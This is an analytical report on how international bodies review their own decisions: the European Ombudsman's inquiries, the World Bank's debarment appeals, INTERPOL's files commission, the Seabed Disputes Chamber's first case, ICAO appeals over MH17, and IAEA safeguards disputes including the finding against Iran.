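Article 228 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for the European Ombudsman, and a 2021 regulation, known as the Ombudsman's statute, governs how the office works. The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman after each parliamentary election for a five-year term. It elected Teresa Anjinho in December 2024, and she took office in February 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the Ombudsman, at Parliament's request.

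Any EU citizen, and any person or company resident or registered in a member state, can complain to the Ombudsman. Complainants do not have to be personally affected, but they must first have raised the problem with the institution. Other people have no right to complain, though the Ombudsman can sometimes take up their cases on her own initiative. She can also open an inquiry without any complaint. On 3 December 2026 she announced an inquiry into how the Commission handles allegations that member states have broken EU law, in *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

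The European Ombudsman has no authority over national governments, or over the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. She does not judge political decisions or the merits of legislation. If the issues in an inquiry come before the EU courts, she has to close it, as happened with her inquiry into the Commission's data on wolves.

### From complaint to special report

In 2025, the European Ombudsman's office took no more than a month to decide whether a complaint was admissible in 94 per cent of cases, according to its *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026). If the Ombudsman opens an inquiry, she sends the institution questions, and her staff can inspect its files and meet its officials. Sixteen of her staff held a personal security clearance for classified EU documents in 2025. The complainant can comment on the institution's replies.

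Many inquiries end when the institution corrects the problem. One subcontractor had worked on a Commission programme until October 2024 and was still unpaid when he complained in May 2025. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission apologised and paid the contractor that employed him, with interest, and the contractor then paid him.

If the institution does not settle the matter, the Ombudsman can propose a solution. If she finds maladministration, she can make a formal recommendation, and the institution then has three months to send a detailed reply. She ends the inquiry with a closing decision, which may include suggestions for improvement.

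The Ombudsman's last resort is a special report to Parliament. She sent one after finding that the Commission had missed the legal deadline in 85 per cent of cases in which people asked it to reconsider an initial decision on access to documents. Parliament approved the report almost unanimously. Complaints about access to documents still reached a record for the fourth year running in 2025. They concern refusals as well as delays, so the record does not prove that the Commission was still as slow, but the Ombudsman was still investigating long delays that year.

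The European Ombudsman cannot annul or suspend a decision, fine anyone or order compensation. An EU institution can reject the Ombudsman's recommendation by replying that it disagrees, whereas the UN Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone from a sanctions list takes effect unless governments act to stop it.

### The 2025 figures and the acceptance rate

The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54 per cent more than in 2024, and opened 492 inquiries, up 19 per cent. About 60 per cent of the inquiries concerned the Commission. The Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* attributes part of the rise in complaints to AI tools that direct people to the office. These tools often gave poor advice. Only 1,241 of the complaints fell within the Ombudsman's mandate, though this was 42 per cent more than in 2024.

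The Ombudsman closed 405 inquiries during the year. In 63 per cent of them, the institution settled the matter or the inquiry produced at least a partial solution. She found no maladministration in 18 per cent of the inquiries and found maladministration in 17 (4 per cent).

Institutions accepted 89 per cent of the European Ombudsman's proposed solutions and 78 per cent of the suggestions she made when closing inquiries. These figures appear in the 2025 report but cover cases closed in 2024, because institutions have up to six months to respond to suggestions. A news release from the Ombudsman gave only these two rates. The overall acceptance rate, which also includes formal recommendations, was 72 per cent (70 of 97 proposals), down from 82 per cent a year earlier. The office called the response to its recommendations "disappointing", and their acceptance rate must have been below 72 per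 cent, since the other two rates were above it.

The acceptance rate counts positive replies, so it does not show whether the institution later did what it promised. Every proposal counts equally, whether it concerns one unanswered letter or the way the Commission prepares laws. The rate also leaves out problems that an institution fixes before it receives a formal proposal, as well as changes that take years. In 2025, for example, the Ombudsman praised the Commission for its progress on contacts with tobacco lobbyists, which her office had first criticised in 2016. By the following autumn, she had opened a new inquiry into the trade department's contacts with them.

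The difference in success rates between proposed solutions and recommendations is also hard to interpret. Recommendations may succeed less often because, as the Ombudsman's office suspects, a public finding of maladministration makes an institution defensive. But the most disputed cases are also the most likely to reach the recommendation stage, which could explain the difference too.

### The inquiry into urgent legislation

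Before the Commission proposes a major law, its Better Regulation rules require a public consultation and an impact assessment, which is a study of the proposal's likely economic, social and environmental effects. The rules allow exceptions for "political urgency" but do not define the term. Civil society groups complained to the Ombudsman about three sets of proposals for which the Commission had skipped both steps.

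| | Farm rules | Migrant smuggling | Corporate sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of proposal | 15 March 2024 | 28 November 2023 | 26 February 2025 |
| Complaint to the Ombudsman | July 2024 | November 2024 | April 2025 |
| Why the Commission called it urgent | Farmers' protests, some of them violent | Growing migration and a need to strengthen the EU's police agency | Weak competitiveness, and demanding duties that would soon apply to companies |
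| Record of the decision to skip the assessment | None | None | An email that gave no reason |

The Commission replied that the rules were not binding and expressly allowed flexibility. It added that Parliament and the member states had passed the farm law within two months without substantial changes, which in its view confirmed the urgency.

On 25 November 2025 Anjinho found maladministration. She accepted that the Commission needs discretion to act quickly, but thought it interpreted urgency so broadly that its leaders could call anything urgent. The inspection of its files was particularly damaging because the Commission could not show that it had followed its own procedure for granting exceptions.

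The Ombudsman also criticised how the Commission had prepared the proposals. It had consulted only the four main farming organisations on the farm rules, and it published the document summarising its evidence for them seven months after the law had passed. It had given its own departments less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, to comment on the corporate sustainability proposal. The normal minimum is ten working days, and the fast-track procedure normally allows 48 hours.

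Anjinho recommended that the Commission define urgency, record and explain every exception, and create a procedure that keeps urgent lawmaking open and based on evidence. She did not ask it to withdraw or redo any of the proposals. Doing so would have been pointless for the farm law, which had passed two months before anyone complained to her.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission promised to keep records of exceptions, publish the reasons for them and set minimum contents for the documents that replace impact assessments. But it maintained that all three cases had been urgent, and agreed only to reflect on "more transparent parameters" for the definition of urgency. In April it published these parameters, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". That parameter would let the Commission continue to treat its own priorities as urgent.

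Anjinho closed the three cases on 23 June 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) calls the Commission's reply constructive overall but too general to show whether it would fix the problems. For example, the promise to keep records seemed to cover only requests from the Commission's departments, but in these cases the instruction had come from the top of the Commission. The complainants also thought the commitments were too vague. Anjinho said she would monitor the matter through future complaints and the Commission's revision of its rules. In September she raised it with a parliamentary committee in her speech *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation* (Anjinho, 2026).

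The inquiry therefore led to better record-keeping, at least on paper, but no firm limit on the Commission's discretion. It probably influenced the reform, since the Commission's April document refers to the Ombudsman's recommendation. The environmental law group ClientEarth welcomed the continued scrutiny in *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (ClientEarth, 2026).

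The official outcome of all three cases is "no further inquiries justified", although Anjinho had found maladministration seven months earlier. The office recorded the same outcome for 15 per cent of the inquiries it closed in 2025, so the 4 per cent recorded as maladministration may understate how often Anjinho finds it.

### AI use by experts who evaluate funding proposals

In October 2025, a Polish company that had failed to win money from an EU innovation fund complained that the outside experts who assessed its proposal had used AI tools in a way that made the evaluation unfair. CADE's *European Ombudsman opens inquiry into AI use in EU funding evaluations* reports that Ombudswoman Anjinho found no grounds to reopen the company's case. But on 4 February 2026 she opened an inquiry into the general safeguards on AI use. She asked the Commission and the agency that runs the fund what rules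 applied, how they assessed the risks of outside AI tools, and whether experts had to disclose their use of them. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026) announced that she also planned to inspect documents.

The result came on 30 October, a little over a year after the complaint, when Anjinho asked the Commission to strengthen accountability and transparency in the experts' use of AI (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). Better records could help future applicants show that an evaluation was unfair, but they do not give the company that complained a new evaluation.

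### The argument over non-binding findings

Complaining to the Ombudsman is free, and an inquiry takes five months on average, while the Kadi litigation took more than eleven years. For someone with a late payment or an unanswered letter, a lawsuit would often cost more than the problem is worth. Anjinho also said in The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* that her office can look beyond the complaint and suggest improvements. One inquiry began with the European Investment Bank's refusal to release its environmental and social assessment of a project in Nairobi. The bank agreed to publish such assessments before its board votes on any project outside the EU likely to have a significant environmental impact, whereas a court reviewing the refusal would have dealt only with the Nairobi document.

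The Ombudsman can also examine conduct that is difficult to challenge in court. EU courts generally let private parties challenge only final acts that directly affect them, so the groups that complained about urgent legislation would have struggled to bring a case.

Supporters can also argue that institutions cooperate more readily with a reviewer who cannot punish them. The large share of settled cases is consistent with this, but many of those cases were probably simple, and the institutions may have had little reason to resist.

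The main objection is that an institution can reject the Ombudsman's recommendations when it has most to lose. The Commission did not adopt her recommendations on chemicals, even though it was breaking a statutory deadline. It also declined to give wider access to documents about a proposed law against child sexual abuse. In May 2026 the Ombudsman regretted that the Commission had not followed her recommendation to consider releasing a report by the social media platform X on its compliance with EU digital rules. In such cases the complainant gets a public statement that they were right, but not the decision or document they wanted.

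Giving the Ombudsman the power to overturn decisions would have drawbacks. It would require more formal procedures and give institutions more reason to involve lawyers and contest every point. In the urgent legislation cases, a binding ruling would also have let one official decide how quickly the EU may propose laws. That concern is much weaker when a decision affects a single company or person.

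Non-binding review works best for mistakes that an institution would rather correct than defend. It offers little protection against a deliberate decision that does serious harm while the inquiry continues. This is less of a problem in the EU than elsewhere, because a person directly affected by a decision can usually go to court instead. Someone with a complaint against an organization that is immune from lawsuits may not have that alternative.

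### The six features of the European Ombudsman model

The treaties guarantee the Ombudsman's independence, but Parliament elects her and she sometimes investigates it. In 2024, nine of the office's 415 inquiries concerned Parliament. Parliament's petitions committee also tries to influence which subjects she chooses. In February 2026 it condemned Commission funding for environmental groups that lobby the EU, and then called on her to examine the practice. She can decline such requests.

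| Feature | The European Ombudsman |
|---|---|
| Who may complain | EU citizens, and people and companies resident or registered in the EU, once they have approached the institution; the Ombudsman can also act on her own initiative |
| What evidence the reviewer sees | The institution's answers and files, including classified documents that cleared staff inspect; meetings with officials; the complainant's comments |
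| How closely it looks | Whether the institution respected the law, its own rules and good administration; no ruling on political choices or the merits of legislation |
| What its finding does | Not binding; the institution must reply to a recommendation in detail, and the Ombudsman can report a refusal to Parliament |
| How long it takes, and whether the measure waits | Five months on average, but 23 months from complaint to closure in the farm case; no suspensive effect |
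| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman; the EU budget pays |

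## Appeal bodies that can overturn an organization's decision

In a binding appeal, a reviewer can cancel or replace an organization's decision, and the organization must obey the ruling. The World Bank's Inspection Panel and the European Ombudsman cannot do this. The EU courts could annul the European measures against Kadi but not his UN listing. Four organizations have accepted binding review of at least some of their own decisions: the World Bank, INTERPOL, the International Seabed Authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

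### Deciding afresh and checking legality

Suppose an organization bars a construction company from its contracts for three years because an official believes the company forged a bank guarantee. An appeal body that reviews the case afresh (*de novo*) examines the guarantee and the company's explanation, decides for itself whether the company forged the guarantee, and sets the penalty. A body that reviews only legality checks whether the official had the power to impose the ban, followed the required steps and told the company the grounds. If so, the ban stands, even if the judges doubt that the guarantee was forged.

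The difference also matters after a company wins, because a fresh decision settles the case, while a ruling on legality often sends it back to the organization. The organization can then take the same decision again using a better procedure, as the European Commission did when it relisted Kadi three months after losing in 2008. Legality review still makes sense where a decision depends on policy or technical judgment, because member states gave that judgment to the organization rather than to the judges.

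### The World Bank Sanctions Board

A company that bribes an official to win a contract on a World Bank project risks debarment, which bars it from further Bank-financed contracts. Fraud, collusion, coercion and obstructing an investigation can lead to the same sanction. Since 2010 the Bank and four other development banks have generally honoured one another's debarments of more than a year, so a debarred contractor can lose access to contracts financed by all five.

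The Bank's investigators send their accusations and evidence to the Suspension and Debarment Officer, who runs a separate office and is the first tier of the system. If the officer finds the evidence sufficient, the company receives a notice with the accusations, the evidence and a recommended sanction. The company has 30 days to try to change the officer's mind and 90 days to appeal to the Sanctions Board, the second tier. If it does not appeal, the recommended sanction takes effect.

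When the officer recommends debarment, the notice normally suspends the company from new contracts until the case ends. The officer can also suspend a company earlier, during the investigation. The Board can take the suspension into account when it sets the final sanction, but it cannot restore the contracts an innocent company missed.

The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. The World Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023) defines sufficient evidence as enough to support a reasonable belief that misconduct is "more likely than not". Once the investigators have met this standard, the company must show that its conduct was more likely than not innocent. Kantor (2022), an arbitrator who used to sit on the Board, calls this an "unusual burden-shifting process". This process is hardest on companies that kept poor records. If an agent received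 a large commission for no visible work, the investigators can argue that the money was a bribe, and the company then needs proof of real services, perhaps from an employee who left years ago.

The Board considers the company's case afresh. The World Bank's vacancy notice *Sanctions Board Member* describes the work as "a full de novo review in each case", sometimes with an oral hearing. The company sees the evidence against it, except material the Bank may withhold, for instance to protect a witness from harm. But appealing is risky, because the Board does not have to follow the officer's recommendation and can impose a heavier sanction.

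All seven members of the Board now come from outside the World Bank Group. In 2014, three were still Bank staff, according to National Law Review. The Board's decisions are final, and it has published its full reasoning since 2012 (World Bank, 2025), so companies and their lawyers can see how it treats similar cases.

Between 2007 and 2013 the Bank sanctioned 224 firms and individuals, 185 of them through decisions of the officer or the Board and 39 through settlements. *The World Bank Group*, a summary of the 2025 financial year by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that sanctions held steady and complaints rose. During that year 101 sanctioned parties were working with the Bank on their compliance programmes, and 18 earned release. Most cases have taken at least two years from the start of the investigation, and some have taken more than six.

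Critics mainly object that the Bank investigates, suspends and judges, and that no outside court can check the result. The Bank's best answer is that a lender may choose whom it pays, and that a private bank could drop a contractor without a hearing. That answer is weaker for a public institution whose sanctions other lenders also enforce. The fresh review by outsiders makes up for much of this, but it comes too late for a small firm that cannot survive two years of suspension.

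### INTERPOL's files commission

A red notice is a request to police around the world to find a person and, where national law allows, arrest them pending extradition. INTERPOL publishes these notices at the request of its member countries, and some governments have used them to pursue dissidents and business rivals abroad. INTERPOL's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. INTERPOL staff check notices against this rule, and anyone who thinks they missed a violation can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files.

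The commission can order INTERPOL to correct or delete the data, and INTERPOL must comply. The commission reviews afresh the narrow question of whether the data meets INTERPOL's rules, and does not decide whether the person is guilty. The rules require it to weigh factors such as the nature of the alleged offence, the person's status and the position that other countries have taken. If the charge is fraud, for example, but the accused ran an opposition party and two countries have refused to extradite him on political grounds, the commission could find the case mainly political without deciding whether there was a fraud.

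Deletion does not cancel the arrest warrant in the country that asked for the notice. That country can still request extradition directly from another government, and police elsewhere may have kept a copy of the data.

The commission's 2017 statute gave it four months to decide a request for access to data and nine months to decide a request for correction or deletion, counted from the day it accepted the request. It could extend both periods in special circumstances. A request does not suspend a notice, though the commission can order INTERPOL to block the data while it decides. Unless the data is blocked, the applicant can still face arrest at a border during that time.

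The commission has access to everything in INTERPOL's files, but the applicant may not see all of it. A country can ask the commission to withhold information from the applicant to protect national security, an investigation or another person's rights. The statute requires the country to justify the restriction and say whether the applicant can at least have a summary. If the country gives no justification, the commission does not automatically disclose the information, but it can count this against the country when it decides the case. An EU judge goes further and ignores evidence that an authority keeps secret without good reason.

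The commission accepted a record 2,586 requests in 2024, up from 975 in 2017, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026). Political abuse may have grown over these years, but the number of requests is a poor measure of it. The total includes requests from people who only want to know whether INTERPOL holds data about them, and the commission also deletes data for reasons unrelated to politics, such as inaccuracy. More lawyers also know about the procedure than in 2017.

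The extra work has made the commission slow. It has acknowledged the delays and changed how lawyers make their submissions (Bromund, Grossman and Magri, 2026, *Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files Acknowledges and Addresses Delays*). Defence lawyers want further changes, and the European Criminal Bar Association's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) makes proposals on delays, disclosure and public confidence in the commission's impartiality. Impartiality is a concern partly because INTERPOL's General Assembly elects the commission's members, and every country has one vote there, including those that misuse notices. The Assembly also controls the commission's statute, which it amended in November 2025 (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026, *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules on the Processing*).

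Delay is probably the most serious of these complaints. A deletion order is a strong remedy, but it does little for someone who has already spent a year unable to travel or in a foreign jail awaiting extradition.

### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. To mine there, a company needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. A company or member state in a dispute with the Authority can sue in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The Chamber's decisions have unusual force because each member state must enforce them as it would a judgment of its own highest court.

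Article 189 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea limits the Seabed Disputes Chamber mainly to checking whether the International Seabed Authority acted legally. The Chamber has no jurisdiction over how the Authority uses its discretionary powers, may never substitute its own discretion for the Authority's, and cannot strike down the Authority's general rules. It can decide whether the Authority broke the contract or the convention by applying a rule to a particular company, whether the Authority exceeded its jurisdiction or misused a power, and whether it owes damages or another remedy.

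Contractors have stronger protection against penalties. Under Article 18 of the convention's Annex III, the Authority can suspend or terminate a contract only if the contractor has ignored warnings and committed serious, persistent and wilful violations, or has disobeyed a final ruling. It can impose fines for lesser violations. But it may not enforce any of these penalties until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court.

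The exception is an emergency order to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. A contractor that disputes a $5 million fine therefore doesn't have to pay while the judges decide, but it may have to stop work at once if its machines threaten to smother a protected habitat. By contrast, the World Bank usually suspends a contractor before the Sanctions Board hears the case.

Member states have a similar safeguard. The Authority can suspend a state's membership rights for gross and persistent violations of the seabed rules, but only after the Chamber has found that the state committed them.

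### The first cases against the Seabed Authority

The Chamber gave an advisory opinion in 2011 but had no contentious case until June 2026, when Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining sued. Both companies hold exploration contracts in the Pacific and belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the firm's American subsidiary has applied to the US government, outside the Authority's system, to mine largely the same areas. The United States has never joined the convention.

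In July 2025 the Authority's Council, made up of member states, ordered an inquiry into whether any contractors were at risk of breaking their obligations. In March 2026 the Authority told NORI that it required "specific attention" and asked three questions, including whether NORI had taken part, directly or indirectly, in plans to mine outside the convention. NORI asked for the factual and legal basis of the inquiry. The chair of the expert commission in charge of the inquiry replied that she could not take a position until her colleagues next met, after the deadline for NORI's answers.

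NORI asked the Chamber to halt the inquiry until it had ruled on the case. The Authority objected that it plainly had discretion over whether to question a contractor, and that the drafters of Article 189 had not wanted judges to micromanage it. It also said the complaint was premature because the Authority had established no facts and taken no decision.

In *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the ITLOS judges reasoned that they could not assess whether NORI had complied, but that the Authority had no discretion over whether to observe due process. They also rejected the argument that the complaint was premature. A company that loses its chance to take part while a decision is being formed ordinarily cannot regain it later, and money may not make up for the loss.

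On 18 July, 43 days after NORI filed its case, the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process and to give NORI the information it needed to answer the questions. It required both sides to report on compliance by 31 August, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The Chamber did not suspend the inquiry or block its findings. It recorded the Authority's promise to keep the inquiry separate from NORI's application to extend its expiring contract. Two days later the Council granted the extension, which Antsygina says was for five years.

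The order is provisional, and the judges could still read Article 189 differently in their final ruling. Greenpeace stresses that the judges did not find any violation of NORI's rights. Antsygina reports that a Greenpeace campaigner called the litigation a "distraction tactic" to draw attention away from the American plans. Antsygina herself thinks it was both a genuine defence of contractors' rights and well-timed leverage. That seems right, since the judges would be unlikely to grant a frivolous request unanimously.

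The case also revealed a gap in Article 18. The automatic delay applies only to fines, suspensions and terminations, but an organization can do a company considerable harm before it imposes any penalty. NORI faced an inquiry and the possible loss of its extension, so the delay did not protect it and it had to persuade the judges to intervene.

A harder question for the final ruling is whether the Authority can hold NORI responsible for what a sister company does under American law. The question may soon become more urgent, because The Metals Company says the US government expects to decide on the mining permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The environmental groups that oppose the permit cannot bring their own case before the Chamber, because only states, the Authority's bodies, contractors and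 would-be contractors have standing.

### Appeals from the aviation Council to the International Court of Justice

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and empowered its Council, a body of elected member states, to decide disputes about the treaty that negotiation has failed to settle. A state cannot vote on its own dispute. Under Article 84, the losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, or to an arbitral tribunal if the parties agree on one. An appeal normally suspends the Council's decision, but a decision on whether an airline is complying with the convention stays in force unless the Council decides otherwise.

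States have seldom appealed decisions of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Council to the International Court of Justice. Foysal, in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, counts five proceedings over Council decisions, of which the Court has decided three. India appealed in a dispute over its ban on Pakistani overflights, and Qatar's neighbours brought two appeals after closing their airspace to Qatari aircraft. All three concerned only whether the Council had jurisdiction, and the Court ruled in 1972 and 2020 that it did. Iran withdrew a fourth case, over an airliner the US Navy had shot down, after the two governments settled in 1996.

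The fifth case concerns Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a surface-to-air missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a claim against Russia in March 2022 under Article 3 *bis* of the convention, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia contested the Council's jurisdiction, lost, and withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024.

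In May 2025 the ICAO Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". According to ICAO, this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. It issued its formal decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed on 18 September (ASIL). Russia disputes the Council's jurisdiction, its choice of applicable law, its findings of fact and its procedure (AP (2025)).

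The Court had not ruled by early November 2026, when the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) that Russia intended to use the case to expose bias among the investigators and courts that had blamed it. The appeal suspends the legal effect of the Council's decision until the Court rules, but governments can still use the decision politically. In September, Australia, the Netherlands and three other governments cited it as a major step towards accountability in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026).

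The Court has never had to decide how closely it will review the Council's findings of fact. On jurisdiction, it asked whether the Council had reached the right legal answer. It gave little weight to complaints about procedure, because a flawed procedure doesn't make a correct legal answer wrong. That reasoning is weaker for disputed facts, such as who fired a missile, because a poor procedure can lead the Council to the wrong answer.

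The strongest criticism of Article 84 is that Council members represent governments and may vote on their instructions, so nobody independent has yet judged the evidence within this procedure. This is also a reason for a full rehearing. Russia's procedural complaints are weaker, because it chose to leave before the Council considered the merits.

### The four appeals on the six features

| Feature | World Bank Sanctions Board | INTERPOL's files commission | Seabed Disputes Chamber | International Court of Justice, aviation appeals |
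|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Companies and individuals facing a sanction | Anyone whose data INTERPOL holds or may hold | Contractors, would-be contractors and member states | States |
| What evidence the reviewer sees | The investigators' case and the company's reply | All of INTERPOL's files, plus what the country and the applicant send | Both sides' documents and arguments, with public hearings | Both sides' documents and arguments, with public hearings |
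| How closely it looks | Decides facts and sanction afresh | Decides afresh whether data meets INTERPOL's rules, but not guilt | Legality and due process, but not discretion | Correctness of the Council's legal answer; untested on facts |
| What its finding does | Sets the final sanction | Obliges INTERPOL to correct or delete data | Binds the Authority; enforceable in member states' courts | Final and binding on the states |
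| How long it takes, and whether the measure waits | Often two years or more, including the investigation; suspension usually applies throughout | Nine months on paper for a deletion, often longer; the notice stays unless the commission blocks it | 43 days to an interim order, with the final ruling pending; penalties wait, except in emergencies | About two years for the 2020 rulings; most Council decisions wait |
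| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | The Bank's executive directors appoint; the Bank pays | INTERPOL's General Assembly elects; INTERPOL pays | The Tribunal's judges choose the eleven from among themselves; mainly member states pay | The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the judges; the UN pays |

### Why states accepted binding review

Governments risked least with the World Bank's Sanctions Board, which rules on companies and individuals. If it decides in a company's favour, the only risk to member states is that the Bank will go on financing a dishonest contractor. The Bank also benefits, because a credible appeal process makes it easier for other lenders to honour its debarments.

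INTERPOL accepted outside control of its files largely because of its host country. France passed a data protection law in 1978, and the French regulator claimed the right to inspect the files at INTERPOL's headquarters. INTERPOL feared that police forces would stop sharing information if one government's officials could read it. A compromise that took effect in 1984 kept the regulator out and created a supervisory board, the predecessor of today's commission. The commission gained formal power to bind INTERPOL only with the 2017 statute, after years of complaints about abusive notices. Governments could accept this power because they do not have to drop a prosecution when they lose a notice.

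Judicial review of the Seabed Authority's decisions was part of the original bargain between industrialized and developing countries. Industrialized countries wanted to protect their companies' investments from an organization in which developing countries would hold most of the votes. Developing countries did not want judges to take over the Authority's decisions about a resource that the convention treats as the common heritage of humankind. Contractors therefore gained access to a court and a delay on penalties, while the Authority kept its discretion. In 2026, the Chamber similarly described Article 189 as a balance between the Authority's powers and the rights of those it regulates.

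Governments took on a greater commitment under the aviation treaty, because the Court can rule against a state itself. The right to appeal to judges made it easier for them to let a council of other governments decide first, and an appeal suspends most decisions, which reduced the risk further. The commitment also placed little burden on states for decades, because the Council encouraged them to negotiate and decided no dispute on its merits until 2025. If the Court upholds the MH17 decision, Russia will be the first state that has to choose whether to obey a final judgment under Article 84 that it broke the treaty.

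## Who reviews arms inspectors

A state that nuclear inspectors suspect of hiding material cannot appeal to judges, as Russia could after the aviation Council found that it had broken the Chicago Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, has agreed to submit many disputes with the states it inspects to arbitration, but not its most serious finding. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the ban on chemical weapons, leaves most disputes about its inspections to a council of governments.

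### Four decisions in an inspection

An arms inspectorate can decide to inspect a site, demand access to particular rooms or records, find that the state has broken the treaty, and report the breach to a body that can impose sanctions. In the nuclear system, a state has less chance to challenge the finding than the inspection, although a mistaken finding can do more harm. It can lead to sanctions on a whole country, whereas a needless inspection may waste a few days and expose a trade secret.

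| Decision | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons, after one state accuses another |
|---|---|---|
| To inspect a site | The state can take a dispute over an extra inspection to the IAEA's Board and then to arbitration, but must comply meanwhile if the Board calls it urgent | The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours |
| To demand access within it | As above | The state negotiates with the inspectors; a commission can hear disputes about confidentiality |
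| To find a breach | The state can argue its case before the Board, but cannot go to arbitration if the Board finds that it cannot rule out diversion to weapons | The state can take part in the Executive Council's review, with no appeal to an outsider |
| To report the breach for sanctions | No arbitration if the report follows from that finding | The Executive Council makes recommendations to all the member states, with no appeal to an outsider |

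### The dispute clauses in nuclear safeguards agreements

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that covers all their nuclear material. Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA, based on a standard text, INFCIRC/153.

If the two sides disagree about what the agreement means or how to apply it, paragraph 20 requires them to consult. Under paragraph 21, the state can put the question to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, and take part in the discussion. If that fails, either side can demand arbitration under paragraph 22. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If either step takes more than 30 days, the President of the International Court of Justice can fill the empty seat. A ruling needs two of the three votes and binds both sides.

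Arbitrators could, for example, decide whether the IAEA had inspected too often. The standard text allows up to 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year for each reactor, so a state with two reactors would have a good case if it received 120 inspector-days. Arbitrators could also decide whether the agency needs a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine ones. But if the Board considers access "essential and urgent", it can demand it at once under paragraph 18, even while a dispute is pending.

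Paragraph 22 does not apply to the Board's findings under paragraph 19, or to anything the Board does because of them. The Board makes such a finding when the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, and it does not have to show that any material is missing. It must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, but no outsider checks whether it has done either.

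Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, trace this exception to the negotiations over the standard text. Governments debated whether arbitrators should hear disputes about possible diversion, and decided that this would weaken the agency's own power to judge compliance. By 2022 the Board had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. According to Fisher and Mayhew, none of these cases could have gone to arbitration, because the agency had been unable to rule out diversion in any of them.

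Neither the IAEA nor any state had ever used arbitration, even for the disputes it covers. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the agency had not invoked its right to one since. Fisher and Mayhew warn that arbitration and special inspections could both weaken from lack of use.

### The finding against Iran

On 12 June 2025 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, but Iran insisted it had declared everything.

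In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amount to non-compliance. It also found, repeating the wording of paragraph 19, that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. Its third finding was that the director general's inability to give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful raises questions for the Security Council. The paragraph 19 finding largely closed off arbitration. Whether Iran had cooperated enough is arguably a dispute about applying the agreement, which arbitrators could hear. But even if Iran had won that dispute, the paragraph 19 finding would have stood, and the Board could have reported Iran to the Security Council on that basis alone.

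Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities soon after the vote (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026). Iran then kept inspectors out of the damaged facilities. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to repeat its findings on non-compliance and on diversion (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

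Before that vote, Iran's ambassador set out his government's legal objections and said that adopting the resolution would be an "abuse of power" (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He argued that a finding of non-compliance needs credible and verifiable evidence, and that the agency had never reported any diversion. He also said that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, and that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons.

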